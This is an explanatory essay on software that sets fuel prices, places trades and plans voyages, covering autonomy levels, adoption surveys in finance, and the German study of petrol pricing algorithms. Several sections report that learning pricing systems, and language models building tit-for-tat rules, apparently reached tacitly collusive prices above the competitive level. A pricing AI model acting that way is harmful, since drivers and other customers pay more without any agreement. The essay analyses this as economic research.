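# Automated commercial decisions in fuel pricing, trading and shipping, and how much autonomy to give them

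## What does it mean for software to make a commercial decision?

In automated commercial decision-making, software chooses an action that a firm's staff would once have chosen, such as the price of a litre of petrol, an order to buy shares or the route of a cargo ship. A decision system is software that turns data into such an action, or into a recommendation that a person then follows or rejects. Some decision systems consist of a few if-then rules that a shopkeeper typed into a web form, while others learn from large records of past sales. Fuel retailers, trading firms and carriers all use decision systems, but at very different speeds, which greatly affects how closely people can supervise them.

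### One decision, step by step

At two in the afternoon, a petrol station's pricing system might collect the station's sales so far that day, the wholesale cost of fuel and the prices at nearby competitors. It uses these data to forecast how many litres the station will sell at each price it might charge. It picks the price that best meets a goal, such as maximising the day's profit, and sends that price to the pumps and the roadside sign. It then measures sales over the next hour, adds them to its data and repeats the process.

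The rounds need not happen at fixed intervals. Events such as a rival's price cut often trigger a pricing algorithm, as *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) points out, so two competitors' systems need not act at the same time. Trading and shipping systems follow the same steps. A trading system forecasts where a share price is heading and places an order, while a voyage planner forecasts weather and fuel use and chooses a course and speed.

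Forecasting and choosing have different requirements, though they look like a single act from outside. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats recent progress in AI as an improvement in prediction and reserves the word "judgment" for determining what each outcome is worth. A station's software may forecast quite accurately that a one-cent rise will drive away forty customers. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much the owner cares about next year's business compared with this week's takings, and the sales data can't determine that preference.

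### A market with two petrol stations

The choosing step is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each of them sells

litres per day = 6,000 − 400 × own margin + 200 × rival's margin.

The margin is the selling price minus taxes and wholesale cost, here in cents per litre. A station that raises its margin by one cent loses 400 litres a day. Its rival picks up 200 of them, and neither station sells the other 200 because drivers fill up elsewhere or drive less.

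Write m for a station's own margin and r for its rival's. Daily profit is m × (6,000 − 400m + 200r). It peaks where a slightly higher margin would add nothing, which happens when 6,000 − 800m + 200r = 0, or

m = 7.5 + 0.25r.

This is the station's best reply to whatever the rival charges. Both stations can choose their best reply at once only if m and r are equal. Then 0.75m = 7.5, so the margin is 10 cents, and each station sells 4,000 litres and earns €400 a day. At the resulting price, which economists call the competitive price or the Nash price, neither station gains by changing its own price while the other's stays the same.

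If a single owner buys both stations and sets the same margin of m cents at each, each station sells 6,000 − 200m litres. Profit per station, m × (6,000 − 200m), peaks where 6,000 − 400m = 0, so the margin rises to 15 cents. Each station then sells 3,000 litres and earns €450. This is the joint-profit price, and drivers pay five cents a litre more than before.

Two separate owners would also both be better off at 15 than at 10, but each has a reason to undercut the other. If one stays at 15, the other's best reply is 11.25 cents. It then sells 4,500 litres and makes about €506 a day, while the station still at 15 drops to €337.50. Rivals may nonetheless collude tacitly, holding prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each expects the other to respond to a cut. Real forecourts have more than one rival, and some customers never look at the sign, so these figures are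 only a benchmark, but they do show the incentives a pricing system faces.

### Four kinds of system

The oldest and simplest kind of decision-making software follows fixed rules. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models such a rule as a function that takes the competitor's price and returns the seller's own. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues had participants build rules on a dashboard that imitates the "repricers" online sellers use. Each participant chose a starting price between 2 and 10, a response for when the seller was winning the sale, another for when it was losing, and an instruction for prices that fell outside the range. These settings allow 67,068 different strategies.

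The designer of a fixed rule can tell in advance how it will respond to any situation, but not what path prices will take when two rules interact. Suppose two sellers each set their price one below the other's, but jump to the maximum of 10 if that would put them under 2. The price then steps down from 10 to 2, jumps back to 10 and repeats this cycle for as long as the rules run, though neither seller chose that pattern. A competitor can also easily work out a fixed rule. In the model of *Pricing with algorithms*, this takes at most as many price changes as there are possible prices.

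A second kind combines forecasting with optimisation. Hillenbrand and colleagues distinguish repricers from predictive pricing engines, which outside suppliers provide to petrol retailers and other trades, and which calculate prices from large external datasets. The calculation in the two-station market is a simplified example. An engine estimates the demand equation from past sales and uses it to calculate the best margin. If both stations run one and take turns, starting from 15 cents, successive margins are 11.25, 10.31, 10.08 and 10.02. The designer did not enter these margins but supplied a method and a goal, which the engine can also apply in situations that no list of rules covers.

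It can also produce errors that no one specified. Suppose the engine underestimates how sensitive drivers are and uses 300 in the equation instead of 400. It will then choose a margin of 13.3 cents against a rival at 10 cents, and the station will earn about €356 a day instead of the €400 it could have earned. A manager who glanced at the 13.3 would have no particular reason to object.

In reinforcement learning, the software learns from the rewards its past actions brought, without a demand equation. The designer lists the prices it may charge, decides what it can observe and defines the reward. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) distinguishes this from simpler online learning, such as the multi-armed bandit, which in its basic form tries out prices and tracks which has paid best. Reinforcement learning also takes account of the state of the system, such as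 a rival's last price.

The most common version in research on collusion, Q-learning, keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every price. After each move, it shifts the entry for the price it just charged towards the sum of the profit that followed and a discounted estimate of the new state's value. If the state is the last pair of margins, and each margin can be any whole number of cents from 1 to 20, the table has 400 rows and 8,000 entries. Because the system fills in these entries from experience, it can arrive at a whole strategy that its designer never considered, including a way of responding to a rival's price cut.

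A language-model agent is a large language model that has tools and a goal and chooses its own steps. One could read a competitor's press release, query a wholesale price feed, write a pricing rule and install it, without anyone having listed those steps beforehand. Hillenbrand and colleagues let language models compete with one another on the same dashboard. Reasoning models often built tit-for-tat rules, which respond to a rival's move in kind, and reached prices well above those in the human markets. Models without reasoning abilities more often chose to undercut, and their prices were low. In both cases the model picked the type of rule. An agent's tools and permissions limit what it can do, but they usually leave it far more options than a list of prices would. Once an agent has written a fixed rule and left it running, though, its prices are as predictable as those of any other fixed-rule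 system.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the extent to which a system finds the options, chooses one, acts on it and changes its own rules without a person. The standard framework comes from a human-factors paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It uses a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1, in the wording of an aviation paper by the American research organisation MITRE, the "human must make all decisions and actions". The right-hand column below adds three terms for the person's position, which fit the levels only roughly.

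| Level | The computer's part | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
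| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | On the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop or reverse its actions. With a human out of the loop, people set goals and limits beforehand but don't watch individual actions. An override occurs when a person changes or rejects the system's choice.

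One number rarely describes a whole system. Parasuraman and colleagues apply the scale separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A route planner might gather and analyse weather data near the top of the scale, suggest a single route at level 4, and leave the steering to the crew. A firm that wants more human control can lower the level of one function without changing the other three. The four functions do not include a system changing its own rules, as a reinforcement learner does continually. Even a person who approves every price may not know that the system's way of setting prices has changed since last month.

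Newer scales for AI agents are easy to confuse with the older one, but they measure something different. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by the breadth of what they do, from "a single automated task" at the bottom to all tasks without oversight at the top. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats an earlier judgement that no fully autonomous agents are yet in operation. A repricer that runs unattended all night is at the lowest level of breadth because it only sets prices, though it may well rate 9 or 10 on the older scale.

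A capable system does not have to be autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and shows how a developer can vary it without changing the underlying model. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes that organisations assess capability and autonomy separately, so that what an agent can do informs how much autonomy it gets but does not determine it. The reason for caution in granting autonomy is that people cede more control as a system becomes more autonomous, as *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues.

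### How speed limits supervision

Some decisions happen too fast for a person to take part, so firms cannot choose freely from every position on the scale. Latency is the delay between an event in the market and a system's response to it, and trading firms compete to shorten it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, timed races between firms for the same trading opportunity, using stock exchange messages that include the failed attempts missing from ordinary trading data. There is about one race a minute per stock in London's FTSE 100 index, and the most common length is 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 25,000 times as long.

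Nobody can approve an order at that pace, and watching is hard too. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) documents market crashes that lasted less than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes that lasted less than 950, and notes that people can intervene only when trouble unfolds slowly enough for them to react. A trader on the loop can still switch a system off after a minute of bad trades, which limits the damage but does not undo those trades.

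Fuel prices move far more slowly. German stations changed prices four or five times a day in 2014 and 18 times a day by early 2024, according to *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025), by Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt. The federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), put the figure at 20 to 22 just before April 2026, or roughly one change an hour. Some prices are much shorter-lived. *Die große Benzinpreis-Täuschung* (2025), from a fuel-price portal campaigning against the practice, reported that in one week of May 2025, 11,272 of 14,276 stations had posted a petrol price that lasted less than 15 minutes, and 3,851 had posted one that lasted less than five. Some of those may have been corrections of mistakes, but the timescale is still minutes, which is long enough for a person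 to act.

The number of price changes makes it hard for a fuel chain to have a person approve each one. If 300 stations each change prices 21 times a day, the chain makes 6,300 changes. At one minute each, checking them would take 105 hours, or about thirteen people working full shifts on nothing else. A chain might well put a person on the loop to watch for odd prices, and require approval only for the unusual ones. The law can change these numbers. Since 1 April 2026, German stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, and the Bundesregierung reports an average of six or seven changes a day since then, all cuts except the noon rise. A manager could review each station's one planned increase before it takes effect.

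Planning a voyage takes hours or days, so it is practical for a person to approve every decision. A captain can compare the suggested route with the forecast and reject it in a few minutes, but may still approve it without checking carefully.

When decisions are too fast or too numerous for people to review each one, people influence them mostly through the limits and the goal they set beforehand. Limits are bounds the system cannot cross, such as a maximum order size or a maximum price change. The effect of the goal can be seen if each of the two petrol stations runs a pricing system at level 10 and no one looks at individual prices. If the owners tell the systems to sell as many litres as possible at a margin of at least 6 cents, both will settle on 6 cents and each station will earn €288 a day. If each system is told to maximise its own station's profit, and does so by choosing the best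 reply to the other's price, the margin will be 10 cents. If one person owns both stations and asks for the highest combined profit, the margin will be 15 cents. The software chooses every price in all three cases, but the nine-cent difference between the lowest and highest margins comes entirely from the instructions people gave it.

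## How many firms use these systems, and how much do they let them decide?

Most financial firms that answer surveys now use AI, but very few say they give it broad autonomy. There is much less data on pricing software. "Using AI" can mean anything from a chatbot that drafts emails to a system that moves money, so an adoption figure is of little use unless you know what the survey asked.

### Financial firms in Britain

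Some of the most detailed figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth industry survey by the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave. The survey, published in October 2026, received 196 responses from banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), and 86% of them reported using AI. Of these firms, 105 completed a longer questionnaire that covered AI agents in detail. Among those 105, 80% were using agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

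The regulators also asked how much the agents could do alone. The shares of firms add up to more than 100% because one firm can have several kinds of agent.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing a person's approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
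| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

News reports emphasized the 2%, which is about two firms. The share of firms where some agent acts without approval is probably well above that. Nearly half the firms had an agent that works within predefined rules, and such an agent may well act before anyone looks. An unattended repricer with a minimum and a maximum price, for example, would fit in that second row. The share can't be worked out from the table, because its categories mix how much an agent is allowed to do with whether a person approves what it does.

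Firms most commonly use agents to help with office work and coding. About 16% used them for automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned uses. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. The large trading houses seem just as cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report.

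This doesn't mean that people place most orders by hand. Conventional trading software follows a firm's own rules or statistical models, and few people would call it an AI agent. A bank could therefore send thousands of automated orders a minute and still truthfully say that no agent executes its trades.

### Counting firms and counting uses

The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also reports 2% for full autonomy, but that is a share of AI uses, whereas the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The matching figures therefore don't show that nothing has changed. The 118 firms that responded in 2024 reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the software could make a range of decisions alone but would involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Decision-making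 was fully autonomous in 2% of uses.

The share of AI uses that are fully autonomous can differ widely from the share of firms with such a use. Suppose 100 firms have ten uses of AI each, and 20 of the firms have one fully autonomous use. Then 2% of uses are fully autonomous, but 20% of firms have one. A figure of 2% of firms could therefore be a fall, a rise or no change from 2% of uses.

The questions also covered different technology. The 2024 figures cover every kind of AI, and the most common model type was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many simple decision trees, with 32% of uses. Banks were using such methods long before language-model agents existed. A model that blocks suspicious card payments could count as autonomous in the 2024 results but not be counted among the agents of 2026.

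Neither measure shows how many decisions involve the software. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the top ten respondents in 2026 had 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of those rated highest for materiality, which is how much a system matters to the business. If one of those ten let its systems act alone, the share of firms doing so would barely change, but customers might be affected more than if dozens of small lenders did the same.

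The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed, so this trend also needs some care. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that taking part was voluntary. Firms with an AI programme may have been keener to respond, which would push the adoption figures up.

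Respondents may also not know their own systems well. In 2024, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because outside suppliers had built some of it. Suppliers provided 53% of the highly material systems in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier, and 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of outside systems. For the highly material ones, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms, according to Legal 500. These firms may not know exactly which decisions their software makes alone, and their survey answers will be no more accurate than what the supplier told them.

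### Why other finance surveys give different answers

Two 2026 surveys of Hong Kong financial institutions differ on how many use agentic AI. The Securities and Futures Commission, the city's securities regulator, surveyed 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August and found that 30% used it and another 25% were piloting it, according to the news site HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. A study by the Hong Kong Academy of Finance's research centre, based on questionnaires and interviews between January and July, found that 13% used it and another 56% planned to, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. The gap may be partly because the regulator surveyed large institutions.

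It doesn't explain why 80% of the British firms reported agents. Both regulators counted agents that write software, so a narrower list of uses in Hong Kong doesn't obviously explain it either. The respondents may have understood "agent" differently. UK Finance, Britain's banking trade body, complained in its *Response to call for views* (2025) that "agentic AI" has no consistent definition. One bank might count a coding assistant that its programmers use every day, while another counts only software that can complete a task from start to finish.

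Adoption figures also depend on whether they include firms that are still experimenting or running pilots. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, discusses a global survey in which over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21% had moved beyond a pilot. Burges Salmon expects most of that 21% to be fintechs (young, technology-based financial companies) whose products handle narrow, repeatable tasks.

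IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, conducted by the research firm FT Longitude with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. Of these leaders, 41% said their banks already use agentic AI, and 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. The second figure is a forecast by executives, in research backed by companies that sell AI, so it is weak evidence of what banks will do in 2031.

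More usefully, the same survey found that about 42% of the banks had no defined "kill switch" for turning off a model that crosses preset limits, and only 19% monitored models in real time for drifting behaviour. A person on the loop needs a way to notice trouble and a way to stop it. SAS also sells risk and compliance software, which gives it a reason to stress these gaps, but a bank can at least check whether it has a kill switch.

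Hong Kong's securities regulator expects firms to have controls in proportion to a system's permissions and potential impact, with clear limits on what the system may do and a way to intervene. It does not expect a person to approve every output. If other regulators take the same approach, future surveys would be more useful if they covered limits and stop mechanisms as well as approvals, since a firm can follow the rules without having anyone approve the system's decisions.

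### Adoption and profit

The financial returns from AI are mixed so far, which may give firms less reason to hand over more decisions. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's global survey, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 40% of respondents reported higher profitability from AI and 43% reported no change, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*. The value of AI was hard to measure for 55% of industry respondents, and for 76% of large institutions.

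The consultancy PwC got gloomier answers from more than 1,000 senior executives at American financial firms. Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026) reports that 77% said most of their AI investments were producing no measurable return, and the same percentage said their firm was not moving quickly enough to keep pace with AI. PwC advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in executives feeling they are behind, but it has less obvious reason to exaggerate the lack of returns.

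Both surveys cover AI in general and don't separate assistants that summarise documents from systems that approve loans, so the figures can't show whether firms that give software more autonomy earn more from it.

### Pricing software

The use of pricing software is harder to measure because few firms disclose it. In an e-commerce inquiry that ended in 2017, the European Commission found that about half of the online retailers it questioned tracked competitors' prices, and that about two-thirds of those used software to do it. Most of the software users then adjusted their own prices. But a retailer can track prices with software and still change its own by hand, so these figures don't show how many retailers let software decide.

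Canada's Competition Bureau reports in *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025) that over 60 companies in Canada offer algorithmic services that they claim help businesses optimise prices. A Canadian Press report the following January, *Competition Bureau hears of affordability, privacy concerns over algorithmic pricing* (Hudes, 2026), presented this count of suppliers as a count of users, with more than 60 companies already using automated systems to help set prices.

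The number of firms using pricing software could be very different from the number of suppliers. One supplier might have three customers and another three thousand, and retailers that build their own software aren't counted. Even a complete list of customers wouldn't show how much firms let the software decide, because the Bureau's definition covers both software that sets prices directly and software that suggests them to a person.

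The Bureau did not claim to know how common pricing algorithms are in Canada. Its discussion paper asked the public this, and whether AI-driven algorithms are more common than fixed rules. In January it published a summary of the more than 100 submissions it received from individuals, businesses, lawyers, academics and consumer groups (Competition Bureau, 2026). Some argued that dynamic pricing makes markets more efficient and others that it can lead to anticompetitive behaviour, according to MLex's *Canada Competition Bureau report highlights public feedback on algorithmic pricing, competition* (2026).

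The submissions to the competition authority are a useful record of arguments and complaints about pricing algorithms, but they can't be used to estimate what share of Canadians object to the practice or what share of firms use it. People who write to a competition authority on this subject are likely to have stronger views than most shoppers, or a business interest in the outcome. Lexpert's *Algorithmic pricing could spur anticompetitive behaviour* nevertheless calls the exercise a survey and attributes the critics' view to "the public".

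Suppliers publish figures such as the number of petrol stations they serve, and economists try to infer adoption from sudden changes in how a station sets prices. But each supplier decides what to count. It might include every station with a software licence, or only those where the software sends prices straight to the pumps.

Surveys could remove some of this confusion by asking firms how many decisions they made and how many of those a person approved beforehand. Suppose a fuel chain's software changes prices by up to two cents on its own and refers anything larger to a manager. The owner could reasonably describe that as acting within predefined rules or as conditional autonomy, and a cautious owner might call it decision support. But if the owner reports that the chain made 10,000 price changes last month and that a person approved 500 of them before they took effect, then the software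 made 95% of the changes without approval, however the owner defines autonomy.

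## How does software set the price of petrol, and do drivers pay more?

German drivers probably paid more for petrol in small local markets where every station adopted pricing software that learns, but not where only some stations did. This finding comes from the most detailed study so far, which was possible because Germany records every price change at every filling station. The economists could see the prices but not the software.

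### From sales records to the price sign

Rivals' prices are one of a pricing system's main inputs. They are easy to get in Germany, where stations have had to report each change in real time since 2013. Britain introduced a similar scheme, Fuel Finder, in February 2026, which gives stations 30 minutes to report. Sales figures come from the station's own tills. The supplier A2i Systems says in *How A2i PriceCast Turns Fuel Pricing Into a Learning Machine* that its product, PriceCast, takes in every transaction as it happens and combines it with past sales and publicly visible competitor prices.

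The wholesale cost is less straightforward, because it can mean the cost of the fuel already in a station's tanks or of the next delivery. Suppose the fuel in the tanks cost 70 cents a litre, the next delivery will cost 75, and the pump price before tax is 80. A system set to keep a 10-cent margin will leave the price at 80 cents if it uses the old cost and raise it to 85 if it uses the new one. Supply contracts also differ in how quickly they pass on market prices. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) assumed a two-week lag in its June report *CMA Road Fuel Monitoring*, but recognised that some retailers' lags are shorter or longer.

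Sales forecasts can be badly wrong if the system simply compares past prices with past sales. A station might earn a margin of 10 cents at five in the afternoon and sell 400 litres in an hour, then cut the margin to 8 cents at ten at night and sell only 150. Sales fell because few people buy petrol at ten at night, but a simple comparison would attribute the fall to the lower price. To estimate how drivers respond to price, the system has to compare the same hour on different days and allow for rivals' prices at the time. If the station has always charged the same price at that hour, the system can't estimate the response from past records and has to try another price.

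Next, the retailer gives the system a goal. A2i's customers set targets for volume, margin and market share, and limits on what the software can do. Kalibrate, another supplier, offers a rules engine with more than 100 rules and validations, so that a retailer can reproduce its existing pricing method. It also offers machine-learning models that recommend prices to suit the retailer's objectives. Two stations could run Kalibrate's software while one follows a fixed rule, such as staying a cent below the supermarket, and the other forecasts demand and optimises its price.

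The retailer can also set hard limits, such as a minimum margin, a maximum price change or a maximum gap between its price and a rival's. In the two-station market, a limit of two cents above the rival would have held the engine with the bad demand estimate to a margin of 12 cents instead of 13.3. The station would have earned €384 a day instead of about €356, even if nobody had noticed the mistake. Limits can also delay a sensible change. If wholesale costs jump by six cents overnight and the price may rise by only two cents a day, a station that was earning 10 cents a litre will earn 6 on the first day and 8 on the second.

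Finally, someone approves the price or the system sends it out automatically. A2i says its customers approve every price before anything changes. Kalibrate says retailers can accept, modify or reject any recommendation, or let the software instantly approve prices that meet certain validation criteria and send them to the tills. A retailer might check most prices or very few, depending on how narrow its criteria are.

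These are suppliers' descriptions of their own products, and they don't show how often a pricing analyst rejects a recommendation. Kalibrate reports delivering 8.3 million prices a month to more than 28,000 sites, or about ten a day for each site, probably counting each grade of fuel separately. It does not report how many a person checked. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, reported that developers of such software said a large majority of adopters let it run without human intervention. That seems inconsistent with a person approving every price, though suppliers may have changed their products or their message since then. Kalibrate faces lawsuits over its software, so it has legal as well as commercial reasons to stress that each retailer decides for itself.

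### What a point of market share costs

A retailer may accept lower profit today to sell more fuel, perhaps because people who stop for petrol also buy coffee or tend to come back. If one station in the two-station market cuts its margin from the competitive 10 cents to 9 and the other stays at 10, the first sells 4,400 litres a day and the second 3,800. The first station's share of their combined sales rises from 50% to 53.7%, and its daily profit falls from €400 to €396. With deeper cuts, the station loses more profit for each point of share it gains.

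| Own margin (rival at 10 cents) | Litres a day | Share of sales | Profit a day | Cost of each extra point of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 4,000 | 50.0% | €400 | – |
| 9 cents | 4,400 | 53.7% | €396 | €1.09 |
| 8 cents | 4,800 | 57.1% | €384 | €3.44 |
| 7 cents | 5,200 | 60.5% | €364 | €6.02 |

The manager's choice depends on how much profit they would give up for a point of market share. If a point is worth €1 a day, the best choice is to stay at 10 cents, because each point gained costs at least €1.09. At €2 the best choice is 9 cents, and at €5 it is 8. If a manager values a point at €5 because head office likes growth, the software will reduce profit by €16 a day, as intended.

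The table's figures hold only if the rival does nothing. If the rival matches the cut to 9 cents, the shares return to 50%, and each station sells 4,200 litres and earns €378 a day. The station that cut first then earns €22 a day less than it did before the cut.

A one-cent cut brings in 400 extra litres if the rival takes a full day to match it, but only about four litres if the rival takes 15 minutes and sales are spread evenly over the day. Clark and Ershov argue more generally that the faster an algorithm lets a firm detect and respond to a price cut, the less its rivals gain by cutting. Software that reacts quickly could therefore make drivers worse off, even though it matches every price cut it sees.

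### What happened to margins in Germany

Clark and Ershov were summarising *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market* (Assad et al., 2024), a study they carried out with Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu. They examined what happened after learning software became widely available to German filling stations in 2017. They had a record of prices at every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018 (described in their January 2021 working paper), so they could compare each station's behaviour before and after.

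The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, because retailers don't publish this, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. In the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* accepted, they used four markers: how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices responded to changes in crude oil prices and in local weather. For each marker, they tested every week as a possible turning point and picked the one where behaviour before and after differed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if the turning points for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other.

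A station would count as an adopter if, for example, it went from five price changes a day to nine in early June 2017 and from responding to rivals in 90 minutes to responding in 30 later that month. A station that only changed its prices more often would not count, since a new manager could easily be the reason. About 20% of stations met the test, and most of the turning points fell in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming widely available, judging by suppliers' promotional material.

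Comparing adopters with other stations would still be unreliable, because stations with energetic managers might be more likely both to buy software and to earn good margins without it. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but should not affect margins in any other way. They chose adoption by the station's brand, because headquarters may subsidise new technology or train staff to use it, as brands had done with electronic payment. Outsiders could not observe headquarters' decisions either, so the economists used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy.

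If most of a brand's stations adopt the software in the same summer, headquarters rather than individual station managers probably pushed for it. The method uses brand-related differences in adoption to estimate the software's effect. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

The economists then split the results by the number of local competitors. If the software only forecast demand better, it should also help stations with no rivals. If it weakened competition, its effect should depend on whether a station had rivals and whether they used the software too. In the published article, margins rose only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

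In an early working paper from the study, Assad and the same co-authors reported a smaller rise for two-station markets than they did later.

| Version | How it identified adopters | Stations counted as adopters | Average rise in margin | Rise where all local stations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early working paper | Breaks in several markers | – | 9%, only where stations had rivals | 28% (two stations) |
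| January 2021 working paper | Two of three markers | About 30% | About 9% | About 38% (two stations) |
| Accepted version, as summarised in 2023 | Two of four markers | About 20% | About 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The pattern is the same in all three versions, and it matters more to the argument than any single percentage. But between the last two versions, the share of adopters fell by a third while the average effect rose from 9% to 15%, so the estimate depends on how the economists decided who had the software.

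In the 2021 paper, adoption raised prices by an average of about 0.6 cents a litre, or 30 cents on a 50-litre tank. Where both stations in a two-station market adopted, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 a tank. Most drivers would not have noticed the difference, but it adds up quickly for a station selling thousands of litres a day.

Two further findings suggest how the software might have had this effect. In the 2021 paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits the idea that the systems gradually learned to collude tacitly. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, while their response to price rises did not change. As in the two-station market, a station has little reason to cut its price if its rival will immediately do the same.

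### Could something else explain the German result?

The study's most obvious weakness is that it infers adoption from behaviour. Suppose a chain set up a central pricing team in the summer of 2017 whose staff watched rivals closely and changed prices more often by hand. Its stations could easily show two turning points within four weeks and count as adopters without using any learning software. The study would then be measuring the effect of faster, more attentive pricing. That effect would be real for drivers, but machine learning would not have caused it.

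The economists used the speed of response to rivals to identify adopters, so the finding that adopters respond quickly is partly a result of the method. The method does not explain why stations in these markets responded faster to price cuts but not to price rises, so that difference is better evidence of weaker competition.

The brand-based instrument has a similar problem. A headquarters that encourages its stations to buy software may also change other things, such as its wholesale terms or pricing policy, and the estimated effect of the software would then include the effects of those changes. The 2021 working paper therefore repeated the analysis using the availability and quality of local broadband instead of brand adoption, since cloud-based software needs a good connection. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger. A brand doesn't control local broadband, so this makes it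 less likely that some other head-office policy explains the whole result. Shell's price-matching policy is not a good explanation either, because it began in 2015, before the data start.

Better forecasts could also raise margins without weakening competition. Suppose both owners in the two-station market know how much they sell but wrongly believe that each one-cent rise would reduce their own sales by 500 litres a day instead of 400. Both will settle on a margin of about 8.6 cents. Once software gives them the correct figure, they will raise their margins to the competitive level of 10 cents, an increase of about 17%. Drivers will pay more, but only because the owners had been charging less than they should have for their own profit.

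This could explain a rise about as large as the German average, but it doesn't fit the other results well. If only one of the two owners learned the correct figure, that owner's best margin against a rival at 8.6 cents would be about 9.6 cents. One adopter should therefore raise the market's average margin, but the study found no change in markets with only one. Stations without local rivals should also have gained from better forecasts, but the 2021 paper found no statistically significant change in their average margins.

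The comparison with stations that have no rivals is imperfect. The 2021 paper counted a station as a monopolist if it was the only one in its postal area, but drivers cross those boundaries, so some "monopolists" probably had competitors a few streets away. A statistically insignificant result also does not prove that the effect was zero. Still, I know of no simple explanation based on forecasting alone for why the benefit appeared mainly when all the local rivals had adopted the software.

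The economists also could not see which software rivals used or how it worked. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, rated the 2020 version of the study as "weak positive" evidence and noted that it was unclear whether stations ran the same algorithm. If rivals share a supplier, its software might pass information between them or react in similar ways. A2i and Kalibrate say they train each customer's models only on that customer's data, which would rule out passing information but not similar reactions. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand in the study.

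Margins can also rise without any learning. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) models a market in which some firms change prices more often than their rivals and respond to them automatically. In the model, even simple algorithms can raise prices while every firm is still competing.

Suppose one station in the two-station market changes its price once a week, while the other's software immediately picks its best reply. The slow station knows that if it raises its margin, the other will raise its own a little too, so it will lose fewer customers than it would if the other's margin stayed the same. Its best margin is now 10.7 cents, and the fast station replies with 10.2. Both earn more than €400 a day, and neither has colluded or learned anything. This effect is much smaller than the German one, but it shows that a price above the competitive level does not by itself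 prove collusion.

Studies of other countries would help settle these questions. France and Spain also require stations to disclose their prices, so economists could apply the same tests there. Germany's petrol market has changed since the study because of the 2026 limit on price rises.

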